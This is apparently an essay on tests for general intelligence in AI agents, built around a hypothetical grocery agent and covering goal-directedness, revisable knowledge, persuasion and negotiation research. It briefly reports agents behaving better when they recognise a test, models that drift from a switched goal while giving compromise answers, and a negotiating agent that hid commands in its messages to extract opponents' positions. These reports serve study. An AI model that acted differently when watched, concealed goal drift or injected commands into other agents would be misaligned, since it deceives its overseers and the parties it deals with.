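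An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Its written reasoning may not reveal that it recognised the test, since Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their thinking. Some of the evidence should therefore come from ordinary working days when profit happened to conflict with the agent's standard.

The testers could separately test whether the agent can question a standard. For example, they might tell it to favour the suppliers who answer emails fastest, when the fastest one has automated its replies and keeps sending spoiled fruit. A good agent would point out that fast replies are no longer a sign of good service. An agent that missed this could still meet the condition, as many competent managers do without ever questioning their targets.

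## Purposeful action from revisable knowledge

An agent that can tell better outcomes from worse ones must still bring about the better ones. A purposeful act depends on the result the agent expects from it, but a thing can also bring about an outcome without aiming at it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a valve would, but it would have stayed there even if the pipe had been too wide for it to block.

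### Routines and purposes

A female digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and inspects the burrow before dragging the cricket inside. In a story that cognitive scientists often repeat, an observer moves the cricket a short way while she is in the burrow. She drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she does this every time the observer moves the cricket. This suggests that the inspection is not the sensible precaution it appears to be, because nobody who wanted to know whether the burrow was clear would keep checking it every few seconds.

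The story may misrepresent wasps. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to Henri Fabre in 1879 and calls the anecdote questionable because experimental results do not match its clear message. The anecdote still describes a possible creature that does useful things in the right order, but not for the sake of their results.

Psychologists have a better way to detect such a creature. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets and received another food whether or not they pressed the lever. The researchers then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness, and the rats pressed the lever less.

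Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that the lever no longer delivers anything in tests of this kind. A rat therefore cannot learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something nasty. It has to combine two things it learned separately: pressing brings pellets, and pellets are no longer worth having.

Rats sometimes fail this test by continuing to press for a pellet they would refuse to eat. Psychologists call such pressing a habit. Both long practice and predictable rewards can produce habits. In one set of experiments from Bouton's laboratory, pressing earned pellets only while a tone was on. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned one during only half the tones were still pressing for the sake of the pellet after 66 sessions and about a thousand rewards. Bouton suggests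 that animals stop paying attention to an action once its result is certain. A surprise or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action purposeful again.

The same rat can press a lever out of habit or for a purpose, and the two presses look the same. Watching an agent succeed at its usual work is therefore a poor way to tell whether it acts for a goal, especially if the work has gone smoothly for months.

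### Worth and effect

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that result. Devaluing the pellets tests whether the value affects the action. Researchers test the knowledge with contingency degradation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. After an animal has learned to press for food, the researchers start providing the same food whether or not it presses. The food is still as valuable, but pressing no longer affects whether the animal gets it, and the animal presses less.

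An animal might also press a lever less because it is ill, tired or full. To rule this out, researchers can teach it to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then let it have its fill of one. If it cuts back only on the action that earns that food, a general loss of energy cannot be the reason.

Both tests apply to the grocery agent. Suppose it emails a discount voucher every Monday night to fill the shop on Tuesdays, which are quiet. The owner then schedules stocktaking for Tuesdays, so a full shop would be a nuisance. The vouchers still work, but a purposeful agent would stop sending them because filling the shop on Tuesdays is no longer its goal. Alternatively, the owner may still want busy Tuesdays, but the agent learns that its emails have been landing in spam folders. A purposeful agent would then try something else, such as a sign in the window.

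The third condition requires both abilities. The agent must act differently if the result of an action loses its value, and also if the agent corrects its belief about what the action leads to.

### Agents that would have acted differently

Kenton and colleagues define this idea formally. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

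Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

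If it goes left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right. Suppose an experimenter then moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going right would then succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch to going left. It should also switch if the cheese is not moved but the ice gets so bad that $p = 0.25$, because it is then more likely to end up on the right by heading left. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done just as well at the start, but it would not switch in either case.

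The two changes correspond to the two tests on rats. Moving the cheese changes what a position is worth, and changing the ice changes what an action leads to. An experimenter has to make the changes one at a time, because if both are made at once, with $p = 0.25$ and $q = 0.1$, going right is best again, so the clockwork mouse would pass.

In the full method, each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, is paired with a second variable, which Kenton and colleagues call a mechanism, that sets how the first depends on the others. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. If the mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice or the cheese, the experimenter can identify the mouse as an agent and getting the cheese as its aim, without assuming either in advance.

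Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where its boundary is drawn. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it is fixed once training ends.

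A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify. If its input includes a report that the vouchers are going to spam, its next action may well be different. The third condition is met if the information changes what the agent does for the right reason, even if the model could be described as a single frozen policy that covered both cases all along. A shopkeeper could likewise read the report and put up a sign without changing how they make decisions.

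### Changing one's mind

When a forecast fails, logic requires only that the agent give up at least one of the beliefs behind it. In July the grocery agent believed that heat sells ice cream, that the week would be hot and that customers could reach the shop, but it sold hardly any ice cream. The usual advice in theories of belief revision is to give up as little as possible, and to give up weakly supported beliefs before strongly supported ones. Years of sales figures support the link between heat and ice cream, whereas the agent had only assumed that customers could reach the shop, so it should give up that assumption first. Giving up the link instead would explain July equally well, but the agent would then order too little the following summer.

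When the agent corrects a belief, it should also reconsider whatever depended on the old one. If it had planned to give the assistant extra hours for the August crowds, it should reconsider that plan.

Beliefs come in degrees, and probability theory describes how far each piece of evidence should shift them. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that its vouchers work. If they do, a quiet Tuesday has a probability of 0.2, and if they don't, 0.7. After one quiet Tuesday its confidence should fall to

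$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.53,$$

and after a second to about 0.25, provided the two Tuesdays did not have some other cause in common. An agent that gave up after one bad day would be too hasty, and one still at 80 per cent after five would not be learning.

The agent can gather evidence by acting instead of waiting for it to arrive. Chai and Railton point out that acting on an expectation is also an experiment, since the result can show that the expectation was wrong. The agent would find out much sooner whether vouchers have any effect if it sent them only on alternate weeks.

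### Whether a general agent needs a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds at enough long tasks must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone built one into it. The result applies even to systems built on Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model. On this view, an intelligent system can keep looking and reacting without ever representing what would happen if it acted differently.

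In their setting, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and a given action in one state leads to another with a fixed probability $P$. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Harder goals string simple ones together in a fixed order, and may offer the agent a choice between such sequences. The depth $n$ is the greatest number of steps in a sequence. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$ if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each such probability that satisfies

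$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the agent's failure rate is 0.2. If the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.072. At depth 1,001, it is off by at most 0.023. The model may still miss rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.016, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still perform well enough.

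The proof offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose a call to the wholesaler gets a same-day delivery three times in ten, and the agent has to make ten such calls. It can aim for either at most two successes or more than two, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The chance of at most two is 0.38, so a perfect agent aims for more than two. When the choice is between at most three and more than three, it switches to aiming for at most three, because the chance of that is 0.65. An observer can infer from the switching point alone that calls succeed about three times in ten. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less clear and the estimate less exact.

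Richens and colleagues also proved that no method can recover such a model from an agent that is good only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Tests of the method used a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. It also became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

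The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents with a failure rate below one half. Above that rate, an agent could toss a coin at every choice and reveal nothing. The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because in Cifuentes's goals the best strategy after the first choice is to wander at random, and an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

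The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, whereas a shop that goes bankrupt may never reopen. Its other assumption, that the probabilities never change, matters most for the third condition. In a world that never changes, an agent has no need to correct what it has learned, and a frozen policy could satisfy the theorem perfectly. The theorem therefore supports the claim that general agents need knowledge, but not that this knowledge must be revisable.

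Richens and colleagues do mention an earlier result that agents able to adapt when their environment changes need to know more, including which of two simultaneous things causes the other. Suppose that on fine days the tables outside the shop fill up and ice cream sells well. An agent can predict a normal week by knowing only that the two go together. If the council bans the tables, the agent needs to know whether they were helping to sell the ice cream.

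The theorem also does not establish how an agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. Testing whether the model guides action requires experiments in which researchers change something and observe what the agent does.

### Work on command

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, hold that a system's intelligence is general to the degree that it can "work on command". This means responding at any time to changes in its task or surroundings, obeying new restrictions as well as pursuing new goals, and reusing what it learned on earlier jobs with little effort. They imagine telling a factory system, "Stop assembling X immediately: here's a specification of Y". The system gets most of its old tools, a few new ones, and a list of defects and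 kinds of waste to avoid, and it has to start at once.

The system should also adapt without stopping for retraining, meet deadlines, and learn new tasks without getting worse at old ones. When a prediction fails, it should repair the part of its model that caused the error, in proportion to the size of the error.

This test of generality has a clear advantage over a fixed list of tasks, because nobody can prepare for an unannounced change. The word "immediately" should be read loosely, since a skilled worker might need a few days to learn to build Y. The proposal also leaves open whether the system notices changes that nobody points out. A factory system could switch to Y within seconds of an order, yet keep building it the same way for weeks after the parts supplier changed the screw size.

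Steunebrink and colleagues concluded that deep learning cannot meet their standard, because a deployed model multiplies its input by a set of weights that never change. That conclusion was too hasty, because a language model can take a new specification as part of its input and start on a new task with the same weights it used for the previous one. Fixed weights are a bigger obstacle to keeping what the model learns about the new task than to starting it.

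Some people also expect an AGI to keep reconsidering its old experience while it works. Suppose the grocery agent finds out in autumn that the clock on the till has been an hour fast since May. It now has to revise every conclusion it drew that summer about busy hours, even though there have been no new sales. To do this, it needs either the old records or a note of what each conclusion was based on. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could not have done this alone, because it kept nothing from one request to the next and only its developers could retrain it. An agent with a file of notes can make these corrections, provided it recognizes that it needs to reread them.

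### Language models in grids and markets

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a language model acts for a goal or merely tends to reach it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. It made more mistakes when the grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

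They then added a key. In one version it opened a locked door that blocked the way, and in others it had no use.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a locked door | 100% | 100% |
| Key present, but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model used the key well when the key was needed, and mostly ignored it when there was no door. But it still collected the useless key about one time in six, and three quarters of its wrong moves in that version were towards the key. This resembles a mild form of the rats' habit, in that the model sometimes still pursued a usually valuable object when it was worth nothing. Performance fell only slightly, from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent, and the drop could easily be chance, with only about a hundred attempts of each kind.

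Arghal and colleagues also extracted a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, so some apparent mistakes may be sensible moves given errors in the map. As with values, though, researchers would have to alter the map to show that the model uses it.

The researchers let the model see the whole grid, partly because language-model agents did poorly when some of it was hidden. Even leading models needlessly revisited areas they had already explored. An agent that cannot see everything has to remember what it has learned and update it, so this weakness bears directly on revisable knowledge.

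A model may perform poorly because it lacks a skill, or because it has the skill and does not apply it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing a model's results with what its abilities should allow. According to Arghal and colleagues, that work found that goal-directedness is measurably different from performance and fairly consistent across tasks.

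An agent given a new goal can retain traces of the old one. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, had language models trade stocks in a simulation and switched their goal during the run. The goals included making profits and keeping down the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. When the switch alone made models drift from their assigned goal, they nearly always described a mixture of goals at the end, such as a portfolio that was both profitable and clean. Only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal outright. When an agent works on command, this blending could be worse than refusal, because an owner who hears a reasonable-sounding compromise may not notice that the agent has not fully switched goals.

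Input length becomes another problem in long runs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can use much less text effectively than their official limits allow, and that they do much worse when a task is spread over several turns than when they get it all at once. The grocery agent's notes and emails grow every week, so by December a correction it made in March may still be in its input but no longer have any effect.

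Storing corrections in the weights would avoid this. Continual learning, which means gaining and keeping knowledge during use, is meant to do that. The main obstacle is forgetting. SEAL, the system that writes its own study notes, gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones. Notes in a file are safer for now because they don't damage old skills in this way, but the agent has to find the right note at the right time.

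The most encouraging case so far is the hyperagent that traced its falling accuracy to its own previous correction. However, it had a clear score after every round, whereas a shopkeeper often has to infer a mistake from signs such as a late delivery or a puzzled customer.

### When notes are knowledge

An agent's file of notes is part of the combined knowledge of the model and notes if the agent uses the file much as a person uses memory. The agent must consult a note when it matters without anyone telling it to, act differently because of the note, and be able to correct the note when evidence goes against it.

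Files differ from good memories most often in how they handle corrections. Suppose the agent's notes include "the dairy is shut on Mondays", but its weekly plan has milk arriving on Monday morning. If the agent reads only one of these at a time, it may act on each in turn without noticing the conflict. People hold contradictory beliefs too, so an occasional conflict should not disqualify an agent. But if correcting one note regularly leaves conflicting notes unchanged, the agent has something closer to a set of separate reminders than to a model of the shop.

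As with standards, who first wrote a note should not matter. If the owner supplied a page of facts about suppliers, the agent should be judged on whether it will overrule the page when a supplier's behaviour contradicts it.

### Changing a fact midway

A test of the third condition can use an idea from the experiments on rats. Suppose the grocery agent starts selling breakfast boxes at eight on Saturdays. It relies on a bakery that delivers at six, and it sells the boxes at a loss to try to win a contract with a nearby hotel. The testers run many copies of the agent in a simulated town and deliberately let the plan succeed for two months, because predictable success turned the rats' pressing into a habit.

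The testers then divide the copies into four groups.

1. *Changed effect.* The small print on a bakery invoice announces that Saturday bread will now arrive at eleven.
2. *Lost worth.* The local paper, which the agent receives by email, reports that the hotel is closing for good.
3. *Irrelevant change.* The small print announces a new time for Wednesday's cakes, which are not part of the boxes.
4. *No change.* Everything carries on as before.

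A purposeful agent in the group with late bread would find another bakery or move the collection time. An agent in the group that lost the hotel would stop selling boxes at a loss. In the other two groups, the agent would leave the plan alone. The most important decision is the first one after the news, before any customer has complained, because the agent could make later changes in response to complaints without having corrected any belief. Testers should also record how many complaints an agent that missed the small print receives before it changes its plan.

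Suppose there are 20 copies in each group. If 16 in one group change their plans when the bread is late, and 6 in the other change theirs when only the cakes have moved, some of the 16 would probably have changed their plans without any relevant news. The difference is 10 out of 20, so a fair estimate is that the news about the bread caused the change in half the copies.

A copy might also fail because it is bad at planning. To check this, the testers give the job to new copies and tell them from the start that bread comes at eleven. If the new copies plan properly and the experienced ones do not, the experienced ones were able to plan but failed to revise their belief.

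A week later, the testers clear the conversation, leave the notes in place and ask each successful copy to plan the assistant's Saturday hours, without mentioning bread. A copy that has her come in at six to meet the van has corrected its plan for the boxes but not its understanding of the shop. Deleting the relevant note from a duplicate would show whether the correction was stored in that note. Finally, the bakery goes back to delivering at six, with the change again stated in the small print, and the testers see whether the agent gives up its new belief as readily as its old one.

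## Deliberate interaction through negotiation and persuasion

The grocery agent had to notice the bakery's new delivery time and plan around it. But a baker chose that time, and she might change it if someone gave her a reason. To find one, the agent has to consider what she believes and wants, while she forms her own view of the agent.

### What makes an interaction deliberate

Suppose the agent guesses from the baker's emails that the shop's order is too small to justify an early delivery, and offers to double it. The baker replies that the order is fine, but her driver has a new baby and can't start before nine. The agent drops the offer and proposes that the shop's assistant collect the bread at six. The baker agrees, provided the shop takes forty loaves every Saturday until Easter. The agent keeps paying for the forty loaves through a bad February.

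The agent began with an idea of what the baker wanted and chose an offer it thought would influence her. It changed the offer when her reply showed that the idea was wrong, and then made a commitment that governed what it did later. Some deliberate interactions need no commitment. Haggling over a second-hand lamp, for example, ends when the buyer pays. But an agent that could never make commitments would lose any deal in which the other side had to act first.

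Influence can also be a side effect. A catchy advertisement may run through a child's head for weeks and put her off the product. The advertiser meant to influence buyers, but nobody chose the tune for its effect on her, and the recording plays the same way whatever she thinks of it.

A social media feed is a harder case. Its ranking program picks posts by predicting which ones a user will choose to click on, but it doesn't represent her reasons, so it interacts deliberately only on a loose reading. Suppose a woman looks at prams because she is buying a present for a friend. Anyone who understood her reason would stop showing her prams once she had bought one. The program has only learned that people who look at prams often look at cots, so it will show her both until her clicks change. If the feed also alters her views about parenthood, nothing in the program aimed at that change.

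*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* contrasts such feeds with chatbots, which merge many sources into one account, tailor it using information about the user and suggest a next step. A chatbot therefore has the means to interact deliberately, though it may still give everyone much the same answer.

Computer scientists have long expected agents to have some social ability. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces this expectation to Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995, and describes early languages in which programs sent each other messages labelled as questions, statements or offers. The designers borrowed from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who pointed out that saying "I promise" is itself an action. Exchanging such messages is a weaker standard than deliberate interaction, because two programs can label their messages correctly by following fixed rules,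 without either representing what the other wants.

### Meaning something and being bound by it

Under Paul Grice's theory of meaning, which Dennett relied on, communication is a special kind of deliberate interaction. On Grice's 1957 account, a speaker who means something intends her audience to recognise what she wants them to believe, and to believe it partly because they recognise that she wants them to.

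Suppose the agent wants a supplier to know that a rival has quoted a lower price. It could say so, or it could leave the rival's quote at the bottom of a forwarded email, as if by accident. The supplier may form the same belief either way, but the agent means something by its action only in the first case, because the second method works best if the supplier doesn't notice the intention. Both are deliberate interactions, so the condition covers deceptive negotiators as well as honest ones, much as value appraisal covers agents with bad values.

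Philip Pettit describes a more demanding capacity, which he calls being conversable. Others can reason with a conversable agent, so it must be open to persuasion as well as able to persuade. They can also hold it to what it says. In *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), Pettit explains commitments by the excuses that a speaker gives up. Suppose someone only reports that she intends to help. If she then fails to help, she can say that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. She gives up the first excuse if she avows the intention, and both if she pledges to help.

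An agent makes a pledge when it tells a baker "I will take forty loaves until Easter", whereas "I expect to take forty loaves" is only a forecast. A language model with fixed weights cannot keep a pledge by itself after the conversation ends, but the model and its notes together can, as long as the agent consults the notes when another baker offers a lower price.

### Dividing a gain

In 1950, John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two parties should divide a gain that they can only get by agreeing. Suppose the shop and a cheesemaker can make £10 a week by working together. If the talks fail, the shop can make £2 from another cheese and she can make £4 at a market. These are their fallbacks. Nash's solution is the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If $x$ is the shop's share, it solves

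$$\max_x \; (x-2)\big((10-x)-4\big).$$

The product is 3 if the shop gets £3, 4 if it gets £4, and 3 again if it gets £5. The shop should therefore get £4 and the cheesemaker £6. Each receives their fallback plus half of the £4 that the agreement adds. Nash derived the rule from a few requirements, including that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get equal shares.

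Eloquence doesn't change this calculation, but a better fallback does. If the agent finds another cheese that would bring in £4, each side gets £5.

In practice, neither side can see the other's fallback, so what each believes about it matters. Suppose the cheesemaker wrongly thinks the market has closed for the winter and she could make only £2 elsewhere. She would then consider £5 each fair, although her real fallback entitles her to £6 under Nash's rule. The agent can predict this only if it tracks her beliefs separately from the facts.

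### Moving a belief

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) asked how far one party can influence another who fully understands the situation. In their example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty and will convict if that likelihood reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report its result truthfully.

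With no investigation, the judge never convicts. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so three times in seven when he is innocent. The chance that it points to guilt is then

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6,$$

and the chance that the defendant is guilty, given that result, is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. That is just enough for the judge, so she convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

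She has gained nothing from the evidence, even though nobody lied to her and she drew the right conclusion from it. In every hundred cases, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor's success depends on knowing the judge's standard of proof. If she actually requires a 60 per cent chance of guilt, his investigation will never produce a conviction, whereas one designed for that threshold would produce a conviction half the time. His success also depends on his commitment to report whatever he finds. If he could hide results that pointed to innocence, she would have reason to discount the results he did report.

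### Whether intelligence is social in origin

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human thinking is distinctive because our ancestors had to cooperate, which meant sharing goals and attending to things together. In 2007, a team that was led by Esther Herrmann and included Tomasello gave the same tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution from someone else, the children succeeded about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third. Joseph Henrich, whom Bakshi cites, goes further and treats the "collective brain" as the real unit of human intelligence, because people build on knowledge copied from earlier generations.

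Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) apply this thinking to machines in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They argue that the main obstacle to progress is shifting from absorbing existing data to generating new data, and they take networks of interacting agents as a model for doing so. For example, an opponent that keeps improving keeps setting new problems. A related abstract, *No agent is an island* (2023), cites the video games Capture the Flag and StarCraft II, which AI agents mastered by training in populations. Agüera y Arcas connects modelling others with the history of life. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, which introduces his book of the same name, computational entities that enter into symbiosis must model each other.

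Paquette (2020) defends the boldest version of this view in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, holding that social interaction comes first and intelligence emerges from it. One of his arguments is that words have no meaning of their own, so a learner needs someone who already knows their meanings. He concludes that a system cannot acquire knowledge just by processing large amounts of data. Language models have since learned a great deal in roughly that way. Paquette could reply that the text they learned from is a record of people talking to each other, but that would still mean a system can benefit from social interaction without taking part in it.

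Paquette also counts a single neuron as an agent, and any effect of one agent on another as a social interaction. On those definitions, the neurons in an isolated brain interact socially. The claim that intelligence is social is then hard to deny, but it no longer implies that a general intelligence must deal with other people.

Even the more careful versions don't establish the fourth condition. Like the evolutionary requirement on Bakshi's list, they concern how intelligence arose, and a person alone on an island is still intelligent. The evidence is also mostly about learning from others, which doesn't require deliberate interaction. An apprentice can learn by silently copying a baker's hand movements, without trying to affect the baker.

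A better argument is that selling, teaching, managing and settling disputes are a large part of what people do, so a system that could do none of them would have a serious gap in its abilities. But the argument supports the condition only if those tasks require a model of the other person. A system might be able to do them with fluent language and good habits instead.

### Theory of mind and rewording

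Ward requires persons to have theory of mind, a grasp of other minds. In the standard test of this ability, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it while he is away. Between the ages of three and four, children begin to say that he will look in the cupboard, because he falsely believes the chocolate is still there.

Language models do well on such stories. Bakshi cites Strachan and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most of a large set of tests. The models were weak at recognising a faux pas, apparently because they were too cautious to commit to an answer. Street and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 outperformed adults even on sixth-order questions, which nest six mental states inside one another ("Ann thinks Bob hopes Carol knows" nests three).

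In a film from Antikythera, Agüera y Arcas explains why predicting text might produce this ability. A story says that Jen hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died, so her friends decided to do something. On his account, a model needs some idea of how Jen feels to continue the story plausibly. But it might need only the common pattern that friends visit people who are grieving, and patterns like this would also be enough to pass many published tests.

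Changing the wording helps to separate these possibilities. In 2023, Tomer Ullman gave a model from the GPT-3.5 family a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and it correctly answered that someone who reads the label will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, the model still answered chocolate. Shapira and colleagues (2024), whom Bakshi also cites, found that performance dropped substantially when they reworded tests to catch models out. Later models may well handle the transparent bag, which has become a famous example, so new variations are more informative than old ones.

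Models may also fail to use what they infer. Gu and colleagues (2024) tested models on stories such as one in which a shopper carries a sealed tin of mouldy crisps to the till. Most models correctly inferred that she was unaware of the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would pay for the crisps. This resembles an agent that notes the roadworks but doesn't cut its ice cream order. Deliberate interaction requires an agent to act on its inferences about other minds, and a quiz about stories tests only the inferences.

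### Cicero and the 2025 persuasion experiments

Cicero, a system Meta announced in 2022, acted on its predictions about other people. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. A planning program predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

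Cicero's design comes close to the definition of deliberate interaction, but its results are harder to interpret because a player with excellent tactics can win at Diplomacy without being especially good at persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had people play further games against Cicero and concluded that its strength was mainly tactical and that its human opponents were better at persuading and deceiving.

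Debates can test persuasion separately from tactics. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent was given the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

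Without those details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people. With them, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between people. This odds ratio of 1.812 means that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time when there was a difference ($1.812/2.812 = 0.644$). The same details gave human opponents no clear advantage. Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, so it persuaded people without passing as human, which the Turing test would require.

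The result is weaker evidence than it seemed that GPT-4 was using a model of its listener, because that claim depends on comparing GPT-4 with the personal details to GPT-4 without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated this comparison and that the difference was not significant. Their best estimate is that the details raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent, so the details may have helped a great deal or not at all.

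In a much larger and more precise experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models' persuasive effect was typically between 7 and 12 points, and the table shows how much various changes added to it.

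| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts, although psychologists had considered them promising. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

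The second row of the table is the closest the experiment came to deliberate interaction, because the system chose its words for their expected effect on someone's beliefs. At each turn it generated at least twelve possible replies, a separate program predicted how much each would shift the listener's opinion, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. But selecting replies this way also increased the number of claims, so the program may have learned mostly that more claims are more persuasive to nearly everyone.

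Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message. That could be because the models answered each person's objections, or because a nine-minute conversation has room for many more claims.

### Fluent argument or a model of the listener

Persuasive success does not by itself show that a system has a model of its listener, since a good pamphlet can persuade people without one. A message that works better on the person it was meant for than on anyone else would be evidence of a model. The benefit from personalisation is a rough measure of this, and it was real but small. An earlier set of experiments, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT could write effective messages to match a psychological trait, but the researchers told it which trait to match, so it did not have to work out anything about the reader.

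A small benefit does not prove that the models understood their listeners poorly, either. If much the same facts persuade nearly everyone, even a model that understood people perfectly would gain little from knowing whom it was talking to. Political argument may therefore be a poor test of whether a model understands its listener. Bargaining should be a better one, because an offer that one supplier values highly can be worthless to another.

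### Negotiation tournaments

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Some negotiations were only about price, while others covered several issues, such as the terms of a lease, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues they cared about less. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini.

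Agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often but got less out of their deals, while those instructed to be dominant got more. The overall winner was instructed to prepare in writing before negotiating, including by working out the other side's likely priorities and what each side did not know. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and came near the top for both the total value it created and the share it kept. This suggests that thinking about the other side helps, though the agent's other preparation may explain some of its success.

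The agent that claimed the most value instead hid commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. Whoever wrote the agent's instructions certainly chose this trick deliberately, but it works on any model with the same flaw, so it is not evidence that the agent understood its opponents.

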